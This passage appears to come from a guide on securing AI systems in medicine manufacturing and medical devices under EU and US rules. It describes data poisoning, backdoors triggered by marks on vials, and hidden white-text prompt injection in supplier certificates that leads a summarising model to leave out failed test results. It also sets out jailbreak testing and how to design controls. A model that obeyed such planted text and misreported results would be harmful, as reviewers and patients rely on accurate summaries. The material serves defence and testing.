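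ISPE proposes monitoring whether inputs stay within the bounds of the training data and the intended use. This is usually sensible, because models tend to do badly on inputs unlike their training data. But if the training data contains 200 cracked vials with blue dots, comparing inputs with the training data would not flag another such vial.

### Security in the draft Annex 11

Annex 22 would add to Annex 11, so the inspection model would have to meet both. The 2025 draft of Annex 11, reposted in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, has a security section with 20 clauses. The company would need an information security management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and controls that prevents and detects unauthorised access. It would also have to keep up with new threats and improve its protection against them. That duty plausibly includes new attacks on models, although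 the draft doesn't mention them.

Most of the other clauses concern conventional security. The company should:

- divide its network into segments, and review the firewall rules between them periodically;
- isolate systems that no longer receive security patches;
- block unused USB ports on critical servers and scan any drive that people may have used elsewhere;
- run up-to-date antivirus software;
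- use encrypted connections for remote access over the internet;
- regularly hire or assign people to attack critical systems that face the internet.

A separate section on access would require multifactor authentication for logins to critical systems from outside the company's controlled perimeter. Together, these measures would make it much harder for an intruder to reach the model file through the camera vendor's maintenance account.

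The clause on penetration tests may not apply to either example system. The inspection model is critical but runs on a closed network. The document assistant sends its text to an outside host, but the draft of Annex 22 would limit language models to non-critical uses. An inspector might reasonably argue that the vendor's remote login makes the vial line internet-facing. The company would be wise to test it either way.

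These controls also do little to prevent harm by people acting within their permissions, such as the contractor who delivers labelled images or the supplier who sends certificates. If the poisoned images arrive on a USB drive, the antivirus scan will not detect them because they contain no malware. The audit trail would record every manual change with the user's name, and the reason for any change to existing data. It would identify a person who replaced a specification in the retrieval store, but the draft does not require a record of which instructions the model followed.

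Clause 4.5 is more promising because it would have companies use risk management to assess how vulnerable their data is to deliberate alteration and how likely they are to detect it. A company that applied this to the training images would ask what a contractor could change and who would notice. The draft doesn't say that the clause covers training data, but nothing in it suggests that it doesn't.

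Under another clause, replacing a manual operation with a computerised system should not increase the overall risk of the process. Annex 22 has a similar rule for accuracy, under which a model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Suppose human inspectors catch 97% of cracked vials and the model catches 99.8%. The model is better on ordinary vials, but an attacker might be able to make it accept cracked vials by marking them with a blue dot, which would not work on all the human inspectors. To claim that the overall risk has not increased, the company would have to weigh the additional cracks the model catches against the new ways of attacking it, and record why it considers the trade-off acceptable.

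The draft would require a company that uses outside providers to audit or thoroughly assess them, depending on the risk. The company would also need documentation that it can show and explain at its own site, and a contract that covers audits, support during inspections and an exit strategy. A large provider that hosts language models may refuse an audit by a small manufacturer. The manufacturer could then rely on published test results and its own tests, but it would have to persuade an inspector that this assessment was thorough enough.

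### Models that Annex 22 would exclude

The PIC/S draft covers only static models that always give the same output for the same input. It says that models that keep learning during use, models with probabilistic outputs, and generative AI (including language models) "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For non-critical uses of generative AI, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs suit the intended use.

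Security is a good reason to exclude models that keep learning. If the inspection model updated itself every night on the day's images, anyone who could put vials in front of the camera would always be able to add images to its training data. The model file would also have a new hash every morning, so the company could no longer use a changed hash as a sign of tampering.

Probabilistic outputs make testing harder but not impossible. If the document assistant leaves out a given failed result in one run out of 20, a single test on that certificate has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Running the same certificate 100 times would almost certainly reveal it. Companies can do this, but they would have to change any acceptance test that runs the test set only once.

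A language model that gives repeatable answers is still vulnerable to prompt injection. Developers can make a model's answers far more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next token. If such a model follows the white text in the mannitol certificate, it will leave out the endotoxin result every time. The draft bases its exclusion of language models on the rule on identical outputs, and a supplier could respond by offering a repeatable model. The better argument for the exclusion is that an outsider who writes a document can influence the model's answer.

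ISPE wants to allow all of these models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It argues that a ban would restrict innovation, and that sorting uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk, which international guidance treats as a matter of degree. It points to a scheme with three levels of impact. It also objects that the draft doesn't explain what "direct impact" means.

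The document assistant shows why this last objection is strong. When a reviewer approves a batch of mannitol after reading a summary, the company could say that the model has only an indirect impact because a person made the decision, while an inspector could say that the summary determined it. A vague boundary might even make security worse if companies call a use non-critical because someone signs off the output, and then skip the tests that a critical use would need.

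ISPE's proposed measures for generative models are less convincing as security evidence. They include the Brier score, which measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, as well as relevance, coherence and the model's uncertainty. The manipulated mannitol summary could score well on these measures because it is relevant and coherent, and the model's uncertainty about the nine results it reports may be low. A company that wanted to use a language model for critical work would need to add tests with hidden instructions and limit what a successful injection could do.

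### The EMA workshop

EMA has not decided whether to keep the exclusion. At the February meeting, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses, and the regulators took no position. According to EMA's Annex 22 workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing such models, and the agency was still considering the implications. EMA invited experts to an open session on 30 June 2026, planned a closed session for the drafting group the next day, and expected the workshop to produce a report.

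Many of EMA's questions for the experts were about guardrails, which are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how reliable guardrails are, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. It also asked about the risks when the manufacturer doesn't control the guardrails, as with the document assistant's safety filters.

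In its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), EMA asked whether Annex 22 needs to cover tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11 already covers them sufficiently. Toni Manzano of the PDA, an industry association for makers of injectable medicines, was scheduled to present in the session on cybersecurity and outsourced activities.

Annex 11 probably covers unauthorised access well enough, but not tampering by people with authorised access. EMA also asked for suggested wording. One clause could require companies to record the origin of training data and independently verify a sample of its labels. Another could require tests with manipulated inputs suited to the model. These might be cracked vials with added marks for the inspection model, or documents with hidden instructions for a language model.

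### The rules in the United States

US rules for medicines are older and less specific to AI. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, issued in 1997, covers electronic records and signatures. It requires companies to validate their systems, restrict access to authorised people and keep audit trails, among other things. Validation must show that the system performs consistently and that the company can recognise invalid or altered records.

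Part 11 mainly protects a record after someone has created it. If an inspection model accepts a cracked vial because of a backdoor, the batch record is false from the start, and the system stores it securely with a complete audit trail. The company could meet every requirement on access and signatures without discovering the error.

The manufacturing regulations in Parts 210 and 211 address the problem more directly. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains that companies first applied these long-standing rules on paper, then with computers and now with AI. Section 211.68 requires routine checks of automatic equipment under a written programme, so the company has to document how it checks that the inspection machine still rejects defective vials. It also requires checks on the accuracy of computer inputs and outputs, at a frequency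 based on the system's complexity and reliability. For the document assistant, this would support comparing some summaries with the original certificates.

### The warning letter on AI agents

The FDA applied these regulations to AI in April 2026, in its letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the Michigan company whose AI agent had never mentioned process validation. AI was only one of several problems at the company, whose plant inspectors had visited in October 2025. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) also says that the company made its drugs under insanitary conditions. The letter has a separate section on AI, which IntuitionLabs' *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter* describes as the agency's first.

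In a warning letter quoted in ParanoiaIQ's *Regulatory Intelligence Brief* (2026), the FDA told Purolea that if it used AI to help create documents, it had to review them for accuracy and compliance, and that its failure to do so violated section 211.22(c). That section makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect the medicine. The FDA also wanted an authorised person to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Purolea has since stopped producing drugs, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*.

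The letter does not prohibit AI in medicine manufacturing, as a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also said. The letter does not concern security either, since nobody had manipulated Purolea's agents. But a duty to review for accuracy matters for the document assistant, because a signature on a summary would be poor evidence of such a review. The company should therefore also record which originals the reviewer opened.

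### Computer software assurance

In September 2025, the FDA finalised guidance on computer software assurance, a method for deciding how much testing software needs. A company identifies the software's intended use, considers how a failure could affect safety, and tests the riskiest functions most thoroughly. It can test lower-risk functions informally and keep shorter records for them.

The guidance covers software that medical device makers use in production or in their quality systems, but not the software in a device or medicine manufacturing. The X-ray company could therefore apply it to a tool that summarised its suppliers' documents, but not to the model that flags collapsed lungs. The vial company can borrow the method, though it can't cite the guidance as the rule for its systems. If it does, it should count deliberate manipulation among the possible causes of failure. Otherwise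 it might test the document assistant only informally because accidental errors in the summaries seemed unlikely to cause harm.

### Industry guidance

Many medicine manufacturers follow GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice), ISPE's series of guides on validating computerised systems. ISPE published a GAMP guide on AI in July 2025. IntuitionLabs describes it as a framework for regulated uses that emphasises patient safety, product quality and data integrity.

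GAMP guides are not law. A company can cite one to explain why it chose a method, but must still show that the method suits its own system. An inspector who finds that nobody checked the training labels is unlikely to accept the guide as a justification. ISPE is campaigning for looser rules on language models, so regulators may not accept every use of AI that it supports.

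## What do the EU AI Act and AI security standards add?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law and lists several attacks that the rules for medicine manufacturing leave out. Its security requirements don't apply yet, and they will probably never apply directly to either of the vial company's systems. They matter more to device makers, such as the company with the chest X-ray program if it sells in Europe.

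### Article 15

The Act's main security requirements are in Article 15, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data the model receives. A company needs separate evidence for each type of cause.

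Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The company's technical measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems.

| Term in the Act | Meaning | Example for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | A contractor labels collapsed lungs as normal |
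| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | The company starts from a published network with a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Someone alters a scan in the hospital's archive |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined in Article 15 | Someone works out whether a patient's scan was in the training data |
| Model flaws | Not defined in Article 15 | Perhaps a harmless mark that the model has learned to treat as a sign of a healthy lung |

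The FDA's draft list of AI risks is longer, but it isn't binding. Neither list includes prompt injection, although an injected instruction could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. The Act also defines "model poisoning" more narrowly than the NIST taxonomy does. Replacing the finished model file is not tampering with a component used in training, so the company would have to address this under the general duty to resist attacks.

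People could disagree about whether "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders. The phrase plausibly covers a labelling contractor who poisons the images, because the contractor is allowed to handle them but not to mislabel them. An employee who did the same thing would not be a third party. The company should still include employees in its threat model, because the general requirement for appropriate cybersecurity is not limited to third parties.

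### The technical documentation

The maker of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation showing how the system meets these requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including a very short entry on the cybersecurity measures in place. Other entries are more useful against poisoning because they cover where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, for example by detecting outliers. The maker must also include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

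The draft Annex 22 for medicines requires hardly any of this information about training data, but the X-ray company would have to describe how its contractor labelled the images under Annex IV.

Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet produced. They should still keep the full records in case they have to investigate an attack.

### Which systems are high-risk?

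According to a Q&A from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of national device authorities, AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is itself a device or a safety component of one, and if its approval must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses devices. This covers devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III, and some in Class I, such as sterile or measuring devices. Diagnostic software like the X-ray program is normally in Class IIa or higher, so it would be high-risk.

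A device that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption would not have to meet Article 15. If a hospital built its own X-ray model from the same poisoned images, the model could have the same backdoor.

The inspection model is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health does count. A cracked vial could give a patient an infection, so the vial company can't rely on the exclusion.

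An AI system used in medicine manufacturing probably doesn't need to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under Annex I, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by one of the listed laws, and medicines law isn't among them. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sensitive uses such as biometrics, hiring and law enforcement, but not medicine manufacturing.

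The model could still fall under the Act through the inspection machine, because Annex I includes machinery law. But the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of that annex, where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These would cover a camera that stops the reject arm when an operator reaches in, if the machine is a type that needs outside assessment. It is less clear whether they would cover a model whose failure harms patients far from the machine. The Commission's classification guidelines may help, but they were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them after the Omnibus came out.

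The document assistant isn't a component of any product covered by Annex I, and summarising supplier documents isn't a use listed in Annex III. But if the company used AI to rate how well individual reviewers caught planted omissions, that tool would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers evaluating workers.

Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk, so this duty applies to both of the vial company's systems. The Omnibus doesn't require companies to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Showing reviewers how white text in a certificate can change a summary would be a sensible way to meet the duty.

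### How the Act fits with device law

The device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so MDCG concludes that device makers must comply with both the regulations and the Act. Its guidance isn't legally binding and predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus supports the same approach.

The X-ray company can keep one technical file for both laws, extend its existing quality system to cover AI, and assess the risk of poisoning in the same process as its other risks. A notified body would check that the device meets the Act's requirements as part of the normal device assessment. A high-risk label under the Act doesn't raise the device's medical risk class.

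The Act also requires training data to be representative and, as MDCG explains, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". An assessor could reasonably ask how the company estimated the error rate in its training labels, and a good answer would be that it relabelled a sample.

The Omnibus keeps medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where Article 15 applies directly. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B in a separate reform of device law, but the Omnibus moved only machinery there.

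The rules for devices may still change in detail. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip individual requirements because product law already protects people equally well, and it could limit Article 15 in this way. This would be hard to justify for data poisoning or evasion, given MDCG's view that device law doesn't explicitly address AI risks. Ordinary measures such as access control would be easier to leave to device law.

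Some high-risk systems can also meet Article 15's security requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The X-ray company can't use this route, because that law excludes medical devices.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The two main dates in the adopted text are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

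| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which requirements companies can skip |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex III uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
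| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Devices already on the market get a further exemption. If the X-ray company sells its first unit in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15 until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

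It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a company that finds a backdoor in an exempt device would have to meet all the high-risk requirements to release the repaired model, and might put off the repair as a result. A company that plans to retrain every year would be wise to prepare for Article 15 from the start.

### The European standard for Article 15

A company cannot test a product against the word "appropriate", so a harmonised standard would help. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

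The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for Article 15(5). They opened the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July as the end of the public comment period in Germany. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, but the Commission would still have to cite the standard before it created the presumption of conformity.

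To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to let them skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. The organisations would then address the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The draft has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the attacks in Article 15. For data poisoning, the X-ray company might use the following measures:

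- prevent: vet the labelling contractor and restrict who can edit labels;
- detect: relabel a sample of the images;
- respond: tell hospitals to read scans without the program;
- resolve: retrain the model on trusted images;
- control: limit how many images any one supplier contributes.

The draft also fills some of the gaps in Article 15. Its definition of confidentiality attacks covers model extraction, model inversion, membership inference and the theft of hidden instructions. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a section on threats to generative models. Its definition of data poisoning includes data a system retrieves while running, so a false specification in the document assistant's retrieval store would count as poisoning.

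Other sections cover tests of resistance to poisoning, assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and events during the system's life that call for new tests. The documentation section has separate headings for vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures with their tests. It also covers the instructions for use, so some of the security information would reach the hospital.

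CEN and CENELEC accept that some techniques won't suit every system, so a company can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. If the X-ray company tried adversarial training and found that the model missed more collapsed lungs on unaltered scans, it could record those results and rely on signed images instead. Companies can also apply the draft to systems that aren't high-risk, so the vial company could follow it voluntarily.

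### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

Another European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, is already final. ETSI, a standards organisation that began in telecommunications, adopted it on 8 December 2025. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The government wrote this voluntary code partly as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a first version of the standard as a technical specification in April 2025. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK also credits earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

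The code and the standard have the same 13 principles and much of the same wording, so a company that follows one has done most of the work for the other. In both, "shall" marks a requirement. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes these documentation requirements:

- Developers keep an audit trail covering the operation and lifecycle of the system's models, datasets and prompts.
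- They release cryptographic hashes of any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can check them.
- They document how they obtained any public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it.
- A company that chooses a poorly documented model justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls.

The last requirement is relevant to the document assistant because its host may reveal little about how it trained the model. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. A log of changes to the system prompt is only a recommendation, but the vial company needs one for change control.

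The requirement on public data addresses the risk that someone has poisoned a web page, and ETSI recommends recording at least the page's address and the time of collection. The requirement doesn't cover the vial company's images, which come from its own camera and a contractor. A separate recommendation to document the sources of all training data does cover them, but it isn't mandatory, so a company could follow every "shall" and still have no record of who labelled which image.

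EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one, so it doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for it. A supplier's certificate for EN 304 223 would be useful evidence but wouldn't prove compliance with Article 15.

### Working without a harmonised standard

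Until the Commission cites a standard for Article 15(5), the X-ray company has to show directly that its security is appropriate. It can organise the evidence under the headings of prEN 18282 and treat the requirements of EN 304 223 as a minimum for its records. Because prEN 18282 is a draft and can change without notice, the company should note which edition it used and compare its file with the final text later. The notified body may disagree with the company's judgment, so the company should discuss its tests with that body early.

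The company can also start changing its contracts. Under the Omnibus, a supplier of models, tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs to comply, and authorities will be able to fine companies that break this rule. For devices, the duty should apply from August 2028. It would probably cover the labelling contractor, so the company could ask now for the labeller's name and the date for every image. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. If the company starts from a free image network, it may have no one to ask about the training data and would then have to rely on its own tests.

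## What does a complete security file contain, and how is it tested?

No rule now in force specifies how the vial company must organise its evidence about attacks on its models. One workable arrangement is a security file for each system, with an entry for every attack in the NIST taxonomy and any other threat the company identifies in its own analysis. Each entry records a security position, meaning the company's decision about that threat and the evidence supporting that decision.

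### What goes into each entry

The table lists the parts of a security position and marks which ones the EU rules for medicines already require.

| Part | Required or good practice? |
|---|---|
| Whether the threat applies, and why | A risk assessment is required; going through attacks on models one by one is good practice |
| Attack route | Good practice, though critical systems need a description of data flows and security measures |
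| Harm to patients, product or data | Required, as part of the risk assessment |
| Control | Required for access and changes; mostly good practice otherwise |
| Test and pass criterion | Required for the intended use; good practice for attacks |
| Remaining risk | Good practice |
| Owner, who accepts the remaining risk | Good practice for individual threats |
| Event that reopens the decision | Required for changes and periodic reviews; good practice for other events |

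Steps that are only good practice can still be hard to skip. If the company's risk assessment names the labelling contractor as a danger, an inspector will want to know what the company did about it. Device makers have less freedom, because the FDA recommends that they trace each threat to the test of the control against it, and from August 2028 the AI Act will require dated and signed test reports for new devices such as the X-ray program.

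HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, asks for a much shorter threat register, with only a description of each threat and the parts of the system it affects. But its review schedule is stricter than many companies' own. Companies must look for new threats before deploying a new model, at least every six months, and after any security incident involving the system.

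Each position has one of four outcomes:

- Controlled: the company has taken measures against the threat and tested them.
- Accepted: the threat is real, but the company considers the risk small enough to live with.
- Not applicable: the attack can't work on this system, for reasons that the company has written down.
- Dependent on a supplier: only someone else can control the threat or test for it properly.

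### The inspection model

These are three of the positions that the company might record for the vial camera. (The details are invented, as before.)

| | Poisoning by the labelling contractor | Copying the model with test vials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Controlled | Accepted | Not applicable |
| Why | An outsider labels all 50,000 training images | Operators can see which vials the arm rejects | The model takes only images, returns only a score and can't follow instructions |
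| Route | The contractor marks images of cracked vials and labels them "good" | An operator slips extra vials onto the line and notes the results | None |
| Harm | A patient receives a contaminated injection | The copy helps someone prepare an evasion attack | None |
| Control | The company's inspectors relabel a sample of each delivery | Existing limits on access to the line; a count of vials in each batch | The approved design |
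| Test and pass criterion | Relabel 1,500 images; the delivery fails if two mislabelled ones share an unexplained mark | Add 20 unrecorded vials to a trial run; the count must reveal them | Compare the installed software with the design; it must have no text input |
| Remaining risk | A small number of poisoned images, or ones with correct labels, could escape | Copying would take years with known methods | None at present |
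| Owner | Head of visual inspection | Production manager | Head of data science |
| Reopen if | The company retrains the model, changes contractor or finds a marked vial | Outsiders can query the model, or someone finds a cheaper method | The company considers a vision-language model |

The relabelling test requires two mislabelled images because a single one looks like an honest mistake. If the contractor has poisoned 200 images, a sample of 1,500 should contain about six of them and has a 98% chance of containing at least two. With 50 poisoned images, that chance falls to 44%.

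The company accepts the risk of copying because anyone who can run thousands of test vials has easier ways to do harm. It still records what event would reopen this decision, which depends on the line staying closed to outsiders. The "not applicable" entry needs evidence too. If the company later replaced the classifier with a model that reads labels, an unexplained "not applicable" could easily stay in the file.

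### The document assistant

Only the company's own measures protect it against a doctored certificate, while protection against a poisoned foundation model depends largely on the host.

| | Hidden instructions in a certificate | Poisoned training data at the host |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Controlled | Dependent on a supplier |
| Why | Outsiders write many of the documents | The host may train on public web pages |
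| Route | A supplier adds white text asking the model to omit failed results | Someone plants documents containing a trigger on the web |
| Harm | A reviewer approves material that failed a test | The model gives a false summary when a document contains the trigger |
| Control | Software reads the text from page images; ordinary code compares all ten results with their limits; the tool has no email and can't change records; reviewers open the original before approving a batch | The host's own screening; a pinned model version; a contract that requires notice of incidents; the same limits on the tool |
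| Test and pass criterion | At most one omission in 473 doctored certificates; no forbidden consequence in 50 trials with a false summary | Regular tests with known answers, in which every failed result must appear |
| Remaining risk | The model could report a false number or misstate a free-text remark | Unknown, because the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger |
| Owner | Head of supplier quality | Head of supplier quality |
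| Reopen if | The model, a filter, the file format or the tool's permissions change | The host changes the model or reports poisoning, or six months pass |

The company can record many of the other threats more briefly:

| Threat | Inspection model | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model file | Controlled with hash checks | Dependent on the host |
| Evasion | Controlled for image files with signatures; accepted for marks on vials, with sampling to limit the harm | Covered by the tests for hidden instructions |
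| Inputs that slow the model down | Not applicable, since every image takes about the same computation | Accepted, since reviewers can read the originals |
| Recovery of training data | Accepted, since the images contain no personal data | Dependent on the host, which must agree not to train on the company's documents |
| Theft of hidden instructions | Not applicable, since there are none | Accepted, since they contain no secrets |
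| False document in the retrieval store | Not applicable, since there is no store | Controlled with approvals and an audit trail |

### Catalogues of attacks and controls

A company that lists threats from memory will probably miss some. Several public catalogues can help, but they serve different purposes.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that groups methods by goal and links them to documented cases. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's own testers attacked a model that allocated the company's cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a copy, searched the copy for mistakes, and used those mistakes to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The vial company can check which steps of such a case would work on its own line.

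ATLAS also rates how much evidence there is for each method. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the "feasible" rating means a method has worked in a research or academic setting. The rating helps the company estimate how likely an attack is, but not how much harm a successful one would do.

The vial company can use *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), also from MITRE, to choose controls. *SAFE-AI* links threats from ATLAS to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and describes the risk that remains after each control is applied. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and divides them among a system's environment, platform, model and data. Its entry for data poisoning includes checks on incoming data and a warning that the data a company uses as "ground truth" may be incomplete or unrepresentative. The company would still have to work out for itself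 that it should relabel 1,500 images.

The guide is also ageing. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE, and about 101 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The company should therefore record which ATLAS release it used and check for relevant additions at each periodic review.

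OWASP's best-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, suits the document assistant but hardly helps with the inspection model. SC Media ranks the 2026 risks in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. OWASP says the list is intentionally incomplete and recommends its AI Exchange for fuller coverage of all kinds of AI. OWASP also has a verification standard, AISVS, with three levels of technical requirements for audits.

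OWASP (2026) based the ranking on both its community's judgment and data on thousands of real incidents, so the ranking does not measure how often attacks happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same figures would also fit a threat that practitioners overrate. The company should base its own estimate on who can send it documents and what the tool can do with them.

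NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (called COSAiS until October 2026) lists five planned uses, including predictive models and language-model assistants, so both example systems should eventually be covered by an overlay. NIST has released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the company can't yet claim to follow one.

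Unlike the other catalogues, HITRUST offers an assessment by an outside assessor. Its AI specification considers 13 threats and has up to 44 requirements. Under its counting rules, 40 requirements would apply to the inspection model if the company treats both the images and the model as confidential, and all 44 would apply to the document assistant. The company could seek certification for the document assistant because its developers built the hosted model into a tool, but it could not if reviewers just pasted certificates into a public chatbot.

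| Catalogue | Current version | Parts of the file it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.05, from 27 May 2026; later monthly releases are likely | Threats and routes |
| SAFE-AI | April 2025 | Controls and remaining risks |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, from 3 August | Threats to the document assistant |
| OWASP AI Exchange | No editions; OWASP updates it continuously | Threats, controls and tests for both systems |
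| NIST overlays | None finished; outline for predictive AI from January 2026 | Controls, once NIST completes them |
| HITRUST AI assessment | Part of CSF 11.8.0, from 8 May 2026 | Controls, review dates and outside assessment |

HITRUST wrote its published specification for version 11.4.0, so the numbers of requirements may have changed since. Version 11.8.0 also refers to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list (HITRUST, 2026). The company may not have to match the catalogues by hand, because in September OWASP announced a free "crosswalk" between its guidance and other security frameworks.

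### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers send the document assistant 300 doctored certificates and none of the attacks works. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts with no successes, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, 1%. If the true success rate were higher than the bound, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. A company that wants to allow one success and keep the 1% bound needs 473 attempts, which is where the pass mark in the table comes from.

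A rate of 1% is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Someone with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep that probability below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and showing this would take roughly 5,800 attempts with no successes. A supplier that sends 20 certificates a year has fewer chances, but at a 1% success rate it would still have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in the year.

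The attempts in a test are rarely independent. If the testers write ten injections and put each one into 30 similar certificates, they have 300 results but may have learned little more than they would from ten attempts, for which the upper bound is 26%. The company therefore needs to vary the wording, position and purpose of the hidden text, as well as the certificates.

The test plan also has to limit reruns. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If the company makes a trivial change after each failed test and retests, up to ten tests in all, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The plan should fix the number of attempts in advance and specify what kind of change justifies a new test, and the file should include the failed runs.

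Even a well-planned test bounds the risk only from attackers like the testers. In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested by tailoring their attacks to each one. Claude Opus 5 resisted one version of Gray Swan's automated attacker but failed against a better-trained version. Even 100,000 attempts with the weaker attacker might not have revealed this.

The company should therefore run a second test in which skilled testers know how the filters work and can revise their attacks after each failure. Because each attempt builds on the last, the formula does not apply to this test. The testers should record how long they worked, what they knew and which attacks succeeded, so that the company can judge whether a dishonest supplier could do the same.

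### A pass criterion that can survive a better attacker

Attack rates are still useful for comparing versions. If omissions rise from one in 473 to ten in 473 after the host updates its model, the company should reopen the decision. But a criterion based only on rates can fail as soon as someone invents a better attack, so the company also needs limits on the consequences of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

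The company can test those restrictions by replacing the model with a stand-in that always gives the attacker's preferred answer. The testers might write 50 false summaries that leave out results, contain web links and images, or tell the software to close a deviation. The tool passes if:

- it sends no data anywhere except to the host;
- it changes no quality record;
- every missing test result raises an alarm;
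- no reviewer can approve a batch without opening the original certificate.

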